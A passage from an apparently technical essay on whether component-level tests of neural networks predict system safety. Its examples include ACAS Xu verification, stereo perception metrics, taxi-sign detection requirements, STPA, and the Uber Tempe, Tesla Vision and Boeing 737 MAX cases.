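Other researchers wanted proof as well as simulation. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a tool that searches for any input on which a network breaks a stated rule. Two of the paper's ten rules forbid the networks from outputting "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and both held for all 42 networks tested. Another rule failed for 35 networks, though the researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable. The tool ran out of time on a few checks.

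Each of these rules concerns a single output, so a set of networks could satisfy all ten and still steer one aircraft into another over the next two minutes. Such checks remain a popular benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the contest used 186 of them on the ACAS Xu networks.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each instruction exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at a constant speed. A real system has to cope with much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

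The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. A near-collision means that they come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally at the same altitude. The analysis starts from the near-collisions and works back:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks can receive only a limited number of different inputs.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into groups. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
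3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and run the networks to see whether they would have given the instruction that leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat this second by second. If no earlier position is left, the group is unreachable. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system can get from a permitted start to a near-collision.
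5. Replay that start on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and try again.

Bak and Tran usually needed less than a minute to find a near-collision when using the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft was told to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the slow aircraft couldn't get out of the way in time. Extending the system's range might fix that.

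Another case is more worrying because the system caused the near-collision. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system ordered a turn that brought the aircraft back into it.

In a third case, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, two numbers for the same direction. Bak and Tran suspect the networks handled this jump badly. Both values were correct, so a test of the connection alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

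Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove the system safe, and succeeded for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, close to the speed of sound. The networks are meant to work from 100 feet per second up. The proof covers only a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for near-collisions once a second. At 964 feet per second, just below the speeds the proof covers, the original networks produced another near-collision.

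Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same easy conditions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained an average of 17.07 near-collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

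In every same-altitude failure in the simulations, the aircraft carrying the system was flying slower than 453 feet per second. The backward search found one at 882 feet per second. An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe for faster aircraft.

These results are compatible with the encouraging ones from Julian and colleagues. Bak and Tran show that certain near-collisions are possible, but not how often aircraft would meet the conditions that lead to them. A system can cause some collisions while preventing many more, and a comparison of total collision rates won't reveal the ones it causes.

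The study is also weaker evidence against neural networks than its title may suggest. The networks belonged to an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not analyze the original table in the same way, so it may have had similar faults. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined a different table, which gives airliners instructions to climb or descend. A safer instruction was available at 2.3% of its 649 billion points. Some of those points are false alarms, because the analysis assumes that pilots follow each instruction forever, while the real system might correct itself. But in one case, the table's instruction to stop climbing put an aircraft on a collision course.

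The ACAS Xu work shows that a series of outputs can lead to a dangerous flight even when each one looks correct. This can happen with a lookup table as well as a neural network.

### When improving a part makes the system worse

The landing aid's maker may be more interested in whether an updated network is safe to install if it scores better than the old one. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested this on software of the kind a self-driving car might use to find cars and pedestrians.

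The software takes images from two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and one model estimates this difference, called the disparity, in pixels. Ordinary code converts the disparity to distance, and two other models use the resulting 3D points to detect cars and pedestrians.

Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the first model, the original trained to minimise errors in distance and a new one trained to minimise errors in disparity. They judged both by disparity. They retrained the detectors after each change so that the detectors could adapt, and they tried two detector designs, PointRCNN and Frustum PointNet.

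| Measure | Original first model | Improved first model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error in pixels, all distances (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Disparity error, up to 20 metres | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Disparity error, 20 to 40 metres | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Disparity error, beyond 40 metres | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Car detection score, PointRCNN (higher is better) | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Car detection score, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
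| Pedestrian detection score, PointRCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrian detection score, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Cars became harder to detect because most of them are far away, where the new model is worse. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an estimate one pixel too low puts it at 10.3 metres. An object 50 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels, and the same one-pixel error puts it at 57 metres. Both errors count equally in a score measured in pixels, but detecting cars depends on keeping the distant one small.

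The pedestrian result is stranger because Wu and colleagues scored pedestrian detection only on people within 20 metres, where the new model is better. But they had trained the detectors on people at every distance, and the noisier distant examples probably made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they removed those examples from training, the new model raised PointRCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1, though PointRCNN's new score was only about the same as it had been before either change.

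Wu and colleagues explain such results by dividing the gap between a downstream model and the best possible one into three terms:

gap = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the harm done by faults in the information the second model receives. Approximation error arises when the second model is too simple to use that information well, and estimation error arises when it has too few training examples to learn how. A change can make the first model more accurate by its own measure and still increase any of these errors. The cars are probably a case of upstream error, and the pedestrians are probably a case of approximation or estimation error.

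When a system combines two sources, their errors can also cancel. Suppose the landing aid's camera reads 4 metres too far left, the radio receiver reads 4 metres too far right, and the flight computer averages them. The guidance is correct, but if retraining removes the camera's error, the guidance will be 2 metres too far right.

The experiment measures only detection, not driving. The drops of about one point in the car scores have no error bars, so they could partly be chance. The seven-point drop for pedestrians is harder to dismiss, although it occurred in only one of the two detectors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that improving an upstream model often helps the models after it.

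Changes that work individually can also cause problems when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that looks for faked medical images and revises itself in rounds. In one round it accepted seven changes, each of which had passed its own safety check. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas previously it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

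### Recent evidence from driving

Closed-loop tests of driving software take much longer than scoring a model on recordings, so developers have reason to ask whether the scores predict closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. Eight driving systems had complete results on both, and their overall rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order).

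The NAVSIM results are the best recent evidence that component-style tests can predict system behaviour. Older open-loop measures, which score how closely a planned route follows a human driver's, had shown no reliable correlation with system behaviour. The NAVSIM score combines several measures, including progress along the route and collisions, and progress alone had a correlation of 0.83.

The collision measure reached only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems. According to the paper, very cautious systems also did well on the recordings but lost points in closed-loop driving for going too slowly. An overall score can therefore be useful for choosing which system to develop further and still be a poor predictor of whether it will crash.

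*iPad* (2025), which introduces a driving system of that name, tested 20 saved versions of its model. Versions with better overall open-loop scores tended to drive better on Bench2Drive, but those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse. The suggested reason is that the other cars in a recording don't react, so a planner that pulls out in front of one may be marked as colliding when a real driver would have braked.

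Changes elsewhere in a system can alter its behavior even when the learned component stays the same. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested the same object detector in several simulated cars with identical cameras. The cars differed in which parts of each image, and how many pixels, they passed to the detector. Over 155 routes, each driven three times, they made different numbers of braking errors. The car that prioritized places where an unseen object would change its plans braked hard unnecessarily the fewest times. The detector's test record could not have predicted these differences, because all the cars used the same detector. The experiment measured braking, not overall safety.

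### From a safety target to a network's miss rate

In each of these failures, engineers chose a component score first and hoped it would matter to the system. They can instead start with what the system needs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes pictures, a network checks each one for the sign, and simple code determines whether to accept the network's output.

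A faulty warning would have minor effects, because the pilots should see the sign themselves, so the target is at most one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this among the possible causes, allows for two signs on an average flight, and sets a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations for the network and its supporting code.

The next step connects that limit to single images. The system has time to examine 12 images before the pilots need the warning, and it reports a sign if the network finds one in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each miss has probability *p* and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is:

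P(failure) = Σ (12 choose *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12

With *p* at 0.1, this comes to 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. Pai calculates that the network could miss up to 12.4% of images before reaching the limit, and sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. This calculation gives the network's developers a justified target, which is surprisingly lenient for a safety requirement.

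This calculation is lenient because it assumes that misses are independent. A network's errors tend to repeat from frame to frame, as with the landing aid's averaged positions. Suppose glare affects one taxi operation in 100, and the network then misses the sign in 60% of images. In the other operations it misses the sign in slightly under 10% of images, so its average stays at 10%. The chance of at least 7 misses in an operation with glare is about 67%, so glare alone would cause about 67 failures in 10,000 operations.

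| How the misses occur (the average is 10% in every row) | Failures per 10,000 operations | Compared with the limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.5 | A quarter |
| One operation in 1,000 has a 60% miss rate | 7 | 3.6 times |
| One operation in 100 has a 60% miss rate | 67 | 33 times |
| One operation in 10 misses every image, the rest none | 1,000 | 500 times |

All four networks meet the 10% requirement, but only the first meets the safety limit. The system would stay within the limit only if fewer than about one in 4,400 operations had that much glare.

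Pai acknowledges that the frames aren't independent, but argues that assuming independence only helps to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences of images. Pai also argues that random misses are the worst case the requirements need to allow for. The table shows that this is wrong for the 10% requirement by itself, since clustered misses are much worse than random ones. However, Pai keeps the limit on failures per taxi operation as a separate requirement, and a maker that verifies it on real sequences would discover the clustering. The danger is that a maker will check only the average over images because that is easier.

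Testing the whole system directly takes much more effort than testing the component. By Pai's calculation, verifying the component's miss rate takes at least 26,393 independent images. A maker might try to collect these from about 2,200 operations at 12 images each, though images from the same operation may not be independent. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2 operations in 10,000 fail would take about 15,000 independent operations without a failure.

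Some systems need a requirement that limits consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stationary one. The approaching car's software continues to track the stationary car when the network misses it, but loses track after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. A network that misses every tenth image would never cause this crash, but one that misses far fewer images could if the misses were consecutive.

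### Component evidence that carries up

Component evidence is most convincing when someone has already analysed the whole system to work out what the component must do. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this to networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend. The method begins with a proof that any controller avoids collisions if its instructions stay within a set of safe choices. Software then checks whether the network ever leaves that set. These checks took between 47 and 300 seconds. Jeannin and colleagues had used the same approach to check their table.

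The second step checks only the network, but a pass supports a claim about the whole flight because the proof in the first step covers how the aircraft moves. After retraining the network, the maker can keep the proof and repeat the check. If a heavier aircraft responds more slowly to instructions than the proof assumes, the maker has to redo the proof even though the network hasn't changed.

Evidence can also carry over from an old component to a new one that behaves identically. The safety net described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives the same instruction as its table at every point, so tests of the table at those points also apply to the replacement. But this holds only if the rest of the system uses the replacement the same way it used the table. The safety net guarantees the same winning instruction but not the same scores, so a perfect match on the winning instruction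 would not be enough in the ACAS Xu prototype, where existing software adjusts the scores before choosing an instruction.

A proof or an exact match is usually impossible for a neural network that processes camera images, so makers need test scores that closely track the system's safety. Standard detection scores track it poorly. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that weights each error by the danger it creates. On a set of accident scenarios, this score identified critical errors that the usual measures had missed.

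Training a component on a better-chosen score can help the whole system. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that gains on conventional benchmarks may not make a detector safer. The researchers then trained models to avoid the errors with the worst consequences, such as placing a truck further away than it is. When they applied this training to complete driving models, the collision rate fell, because they had chosen the score for its effect on the car.

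*Optimas* (2025) automates the choice for systems made of several AI models and tools. For each component, it learns a score meant to rise and fall with the whole system's performance, then tunes the component to raise that score. This requires far fewer runs of the whole system, though some are still needed to keep the scores accurate.

Even for a simple property such as speed, a component's limit has to be based on what the system needs. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), based on a year of running such systems for businesses, reports that a model could meet its own response-time limit while the service it belonged to missed its overall limit. The landing aid's network might take 80 milliseconds per image, within its limit of 100, and still deliver positions too late if the camera and the flight computer also use most of the time allowed to them.

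After retraining the network, the landing aid's maker can therefore rely on component tests if the pass marks come from an analysis of the complete aid, the tests use whole approaches so that clustered errors show up, and the flight computer still uses the network's output as it did in that analysis. If the maker changes how the computer blends positions, it has to work out new pass marks before it can rely on any test results, even the old network's.

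## Do the certified parts stay safe when a learned part is added?

Good pass marks keep a bad network out of the landing aid, but they don't measure how the network affects the older parts. The records for the sensor, the flight computer and the display come from particular conditions. Adding a camera can change those conditions, including which signals reach a part, what happens when the part fails, and how much the pilots rely on it. A certified part can then contribute to an accident even while it meets its specification.

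### How a new part undermines old ones

Interaction hazards of this kind arise in several ways, and each would make some of the landing aid's old evidence irrelevant.

| What changes | Example in the landing aid | The old evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Parts share a sensor or channel | The camera's data crowd the data bus, so radio positions arrive late | Engineers measured the radio's delay on a quieter bus |
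| Parts give competing commands | The camera calls for a left turn and the radio for a right turn | Engineers tuned the computer for sources that roughly agree |
| Someone switches off a protection | The maker silences a "sources disagree" warning because the camera keeps setting it off | The original safety analysis relied on that warning |
| People get a different job | Pilots now have to watch for errors by the camera | The simulator tests used crews who had no camera to supervise |
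| An old part gets inputs nobody tested | The crew abandons a landing and climbs, and the network reports a runway in the open sky | The computer's other sources raised a flag when they had nothing to report |

One change can lead to another. The maker might silence the warning to deal with the competing commands, then ask the pilots to watch for disagreements themselves. Each step is a reasonable response to the problem before it, but together they remove one of the aid's protections and give the pilots an extra task.

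### Safety as a property of the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a theory of accidents around such cases. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and that nobody can determine it by inspecting the parts. For example, an engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but has to know what is in the pipe to judge whether opening it is safe.

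The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from the leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still well above the surface. More reliable sensors or software would not have helped, because the sensors were known to produce such signals and the software responded to a touchdown signal as its programmers intended.

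Leveson's method for finding these hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats a system as a set of controllers, some of them human, that give instructions and receive feedback. For the landing aid, it would go roughly like this:

1. The analysts name the loss they want to prevent, a crash on landing, and the hazard that leads to it, an aircraft low and off the approach path.
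2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The pilots steer the aircraft, the display tells them which way to correct, the computer drives the display, and the sensor and the detector tell the computer where the aircraft is.
3. They take each instruction and ask when it would be dangerous.
4. They work out how each dangerous instruction could come about, including ways that need no broken part.

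An instruction can be dangerous because it is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time. The table applies these four cases to "steer right".

| When "steer right" is dangerous | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| It is missing when the aircraft is too far left | The radio puts the aircraft 10 metres left and the camera puts it 10 metres right, so the computer's average is zero |
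| It appears when the aircraft is on the centreline | The network has picked out a parallel taxiway on the right |
| It appears too late | Image processing adds half a second, and the pilots correct a drift that has already ended |
| It stops too soon | The monitor disconnects the camera halfway through the correction |

The network makes mistakes in the first two rows, but they could fall within the small error rate that its specification allows. Several of the remedies are changes outside the network, either to the averaging rule or to what the display shows when the monitor trips, so reviewers who start with the network might never reach them.

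STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team can end up with hundreds of scenarios and no obvious order for dealing with them. It also covers only what the team thinks of, so analysts who forget about taxiways will leave them out. But it does make analysts consider the pilots and the old equipment, which they would miss if they only listed the network's faults.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

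On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a production Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a driving system still in development. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US.

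Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes by itself, including for pedestrians and cyclists. On Uber's cars, this system switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent it a braking command.

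The removal did not put the car in breach of any federal safety standard because, according to Uber, every system that those standards required kept working. But it left the car with less protection against hitting a pedestrian. Uber's system was supposed to make up for that lost protection, but in the last six seconds it did the following.

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
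| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and dropped the record of her movement at each switch |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Placed her fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
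| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. The human operator was responsible for braking hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The operator was looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which occurred at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

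Uber had also changed the operator's job. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet. This change let Uber run more cars.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done in 20 versions of the woman's path, with different walking speeds and angles. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even with no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

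These numbers probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, while Volvo's pedestrian system was designed for speeds up to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

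Uber's system could not have matched that, even without the delay, because it was limited in how quickly it could build up braking force. A rough calculation from that limit suggests that if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit at about 35 mph. The NTSB concluded that Uber had switched off Volvo's protection without replacing its full capabilities.

Uber had fixed both of the original conflicts by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. Volvo's braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove.

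### Tesla's switch from radar to cameras

In the spring of 2021, Tesla removed the radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America and gave the learned component more to do. Tesla Vision, a system of cameras and neural networks, took over the radar's work.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, marks on its website which recommended safety features a car has. The Drive reported that NHTSA split the 2021 Tesla cars into an earlier and a later release, divided at 27 April. The later cars lost their marks for forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two kinds of automatic braking assistance. They kept their five-star ratings for crashes and rollovers, according to Engadget's *NHTSA pulls driver assist designations for 'Tesla Vision' cars*.

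The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded testing body, withdrew its Top Safety Pick+ award from the cars without radar. Fortune (2021) reported that the institute kept the award for cars with radar and said it would test the new system. The magazine Consumer Reports, whose scores depend partly on these features, lowered the Model 3's score from 78 to 75.

None of these bodies had found that the cameras worked badly. Tesla North's *Tesla Model 3/Y Loses Some NHTSA Safety Feature Ratings, After Radar Dropped* (2021) quotes NHTSA as saying that its marks cover only the production range of the vehicles it tested. Teslarati's *Tesla Vision* reports that Tesla maintained the safety features were still active. Both statements could be true, because a feature can work before anyone outside the company has checked it.

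Tesla at first narrowed the operating domain, as the landing aid section calls it, while it gained experience with the new configuration. Engadget reported temporary limits on the new cars, including a top speed of 75 mph for automatic steering and a longer minimum following distance.

Tesla Oracle's *IIHS restores Tesla Model 3’s top safety rating* reports that the camera-only Model 3 earned a "superior" rating from IIHS for preventing front crashes, and that Consumer Reports restored the car's Top Pick because of that result. The Model 3 regained both the Top Pick and its IIHS Top Safety Pick+ award later in 2021. That December, about seven months after the switch, Tesla's *Model Y Awarded IIHS Top Safety Pick+* (2021) announced the same IIHS award for the camera-only Model Y.

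When Consumer Reports restored its recommendation, NHTSA's site did not yet list collision warning or automatic braking as standard on the newer Model 3. Internal verification by NHTSA was one way for a feature to be listed, so the delay probably had more to do with the agency's testing schedule than with the car.

This is mildly encouraging evidence about learned components, because a learned system took over part of a safety function and then passed an independent test of that function. But the test used a fixed set of situations on a track, so it could not measure how often the cars would brake unnecessarily on a motorway, or how well they would perform in fog, where a radar can detect things that a camera can't. Finding out whether the change made the cars safer would require comparing crash records for similar cars with and without radar.

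### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a useful comparison because the new part contained no machine learning. Boeing fitted larger engines to an established aircraft, and tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing corrected this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor's angle reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

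On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave a false reading. It read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the right on the Lion Air flight, and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS needed a high reading from only one sensor, so it pushed the nose down. If the pilots countered with their trim switches, MCAS could push again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

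A sensor reading was wrong, so these were not pure interaction hazards. However, the sensing system was the same as on the previous model, where a false reading could produce misleading warnings but could not set off MCAS. On the new model, the same fault could also trigger MCAS, which moved the tail.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the same reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once.

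The safety assessment also depended on how quickly pilots would react. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, says that applicants seem to assume pilots need four seconds, one to recognise a fault and three to respond. The team found no studies to support the official reaction times. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. The first automatic movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, enough for 2.7 degrees.

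The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Pilots' responses to the fault varied too much to count them as a dependable part of the system in a safety argument.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it from high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some certification documents were never updated to match, and that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the pilots' draft operating manual. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue.

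### Would a good impact analysis have caught these cases?

A defender of limited reassessment can reply that in these cases people traced the effects of a change badly. On this view, a competent change impact analysis would have found the disabled brakes, the missing radar and the single sensor without a reassessment of the whole vehicle.

The reply may be true by definition if every analysis that misses a hazard counts as a bad one. A fairer test is whether the method would have led competent people to the hazard beforehand.

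Tesla's case supports the view that the certified parts stay safe. When Tesla dropped radar from the Model 3 and relied on cameras, NHTSA and IIHS suspended credit for the safety features the change could affect and kept the crash ratings, without requiring new crash tests. NHTSA was cautious enough to remove the mark for lane departure warning too, even though radar can't detect painted lines. But it was easy to tell which ratings the change could affect, because a car's body protects people in a crash the same way whichever sensors the car uses.

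An impact analysis would also have listed the disabled automatic emergency braking on Uber's cars, because Uber and Volvo had disabled it on purpose. Uber had not properly assessed the consequences, and Arizona did not require it to. Companies that tested with a person in the car did not have to submit an application to the state.

The loss of the second operator is harder for the defender to explain. Uber regarded it as an operational decision, and there would have been no reason to include it in an analysis of changes to the vehicle. Each change could also have looked safer than it was to someone who examined it separately, because they could have counted on a protection that the other change had removed. They might have accepted a car without automatic braking because they assumed two people were watching the road, or a single operator because they assumed the car could brake by itself.

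The 737 MAX is the hardest case, because Boeing and the FAA did follow the official procedure, the changed-product rule, which covers only a change and the areas it affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the sensor system had not been changed and "was not affected by any of the changes, including the MCAS". That was correct in a narrow sense. MCAS received information from the sensor and sent nothing back, so the sensor worked exactly as before, but the consequences of its failure were different.

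Careful people could therefore follow the procedure and still miss an area that mattered. Members of the review team recommended that applicants also examine "areas affecting a change", which would include any sensor that feeds a new function. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) later proposed counting a physically unchanged area as affected if its old evidence needs to be re-examined. Under either amendment, an analyst would probably have examined the sensor but not the seats or the landing gear.

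Some members of the review team wanted to go further and assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but the applicant could still exclude most of the aircraft with a short explanation.

For its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process asked a wide range of people whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for an entirely new certificate. The experts consistently said no. This is opinion, and some of those interviewed worked for the FAA or Boeing, so they had reasons to defend the route their employers had chosen. But the answer is plausible, because a new certificate would have meant re-examining thousands of unchanged parts, while the assessment of MCAS could have used the same simulator test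 and the same four seconds.

The committee nevertheless wanted more attention to the interface between changed items and the rest of the aircraft, and to the cumulative effect of changes over time. The MAX programme had 93 separate certification plans, but nobody had to present one assessment of the combined risk. The MAX needed a broader review of a few connections far more than a second review of the whole aircraft.

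For the landing aid, the defender's approach works if the analysis covers effects in both directions across every connection and includes the crew. For each old part, the maker has to check whether it still works and whether its known faults now have new effects. For example, the radio receiver might have a rare fault that shifts its reported position by 15 metres. Before the change, the pilots would see the runway and correct for it. If a new monitor compares the receiver with the camera and disconnects the camera when they disagree, the same fault would disconnect a camera that was correct.

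### What learning adds

The 737 MAX, the worst of these three cases, shows that a new part can undo the assurance of old ones even without machine learning. The new part was ordinary software that relied on one sensor and on optimistic assumptions about pilots. This suggests that learning is not the main cause of interaction hazards.

Even in Tempe, people had written several of the rules that mattered. Uber's engineers wrote the one-second delay and chose to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed. They also gave the system no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although they trained their operators to watch for that. The unstable classifications probably came from trained models, but a better rule for tracking objects could have made the instability much less harmful. Uber's revised software kept the history, and in Uber's own simulation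 it braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

Much of what went wrong in both cases happened because engineers put old parts into an arrangement nobody had experience with. Learning makes some of these problems harder to manage, such as the false alarms that worried Uber. Suppose a network checks ten images a second for emergencies and raises a false alarm on one in every million. At 36,000 images an hour, a car would still brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 40 cars, the size of Uber's in Tempe, would do so 11 or 12 times a day if each drove for eight hours.

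False alarms give engineers a strong reason to add a delay, raise a threshold or turn off whatever reacts to the alarms. Carmakers have dealt with false alarms from simple radar for years. But a learned component that handles many kinds of object on ordinary streets can be wrong in many more ways, so the pressure to weaken the protections around it is probably greater.

A learned component's faults are also harder to list. An engineer can list the main ways an angle sensor fails: it sticks, reads too high or too low, or sends nothing. Boeing could have fed its simulator a reading 20 degrees too high and seen the other warnings appear. No comparable list exists for a network that finds runways, because its errors depend on what is in the picture.

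The landing aid's maker can work around this by assuming that the network might report any position, and asking what the computer, the display and the crew would do with each, rather than how the network might fail. STPA takes this approach, which requires no knowledge of the network's weights. But if the aid has to stay safe whatever the camera reports, the computer can't rely on the camera very much, so there may be little reason to add one.

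The clearest difference is retraining, which can change a network's behaviour in ways that nobody chose and no document describes. In the ACAS Xu prototype, for example, the connection between the network and the existing software looked the same as before, but training had widened the gaps between the network's scores, which stopped the software from adjusting the advice. By contrast, Boeing chose to extend MCAS to low speeds, and a reviewer with the right documents could have asked what else depended on the old design.

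A maker can watch for such changes by running each new version of the network on the same recorded approaches and measuring how the old parts behave. It can count how often the monitor trips and how often the computer finds that its sources disagree, and measure how far the displayed correction jumps from one moment to the next. If version 13 finds the runway more accurately than version 12 but trips the monitor three times as often, the simulator sessions are out of date even though the network has improved.

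## What integration testing in aircraft and cars can show

Replaying recorded approaches is an open-loop test, meaning the system's output doesn't affect the input it gets next, so makers also test the assembled system, starting in a simulator and ending in the real vehicle. Each later stage replaces something simulated with the real thing and makes a failure more expensive.

### From simulator to flight test

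Aircraft makers generally use four stages. The examples show faults that the landing aid's maker might find at each one.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | The flight computer averages two conflicting positions and follows neither | Anything the simulator's images or physics leave out |
| Real computers in the loop | Also the processors, which receive simulated signals | Positions arrive 150 milliseconds late when the network's processor is busy | Glare, vibration or a dirty lens |
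| Full ground rig | Also the wiring, power supply and displays, and the actuators if the system moves control surfaces | A dip in voltage restarts the camera, and the computer keeps using the last position | The effects of air, scenery and motion |
| Flight test | The whole aircraft | Rain on the windscreen blurs the runway | Rare conditions, and those too dangerous to fly on purpose |

Simulation is less convincing for the camera network than for the radio receiver. An engineer can describe a radio signal with a few numbers and feed them to the receiver's software. The camera network's input is a whole picture, and the network may respond differently to rendered asphalt than to photographed asphalt. If the maker also trained the network on images from the same simulator, the test results will probably look better than they should.

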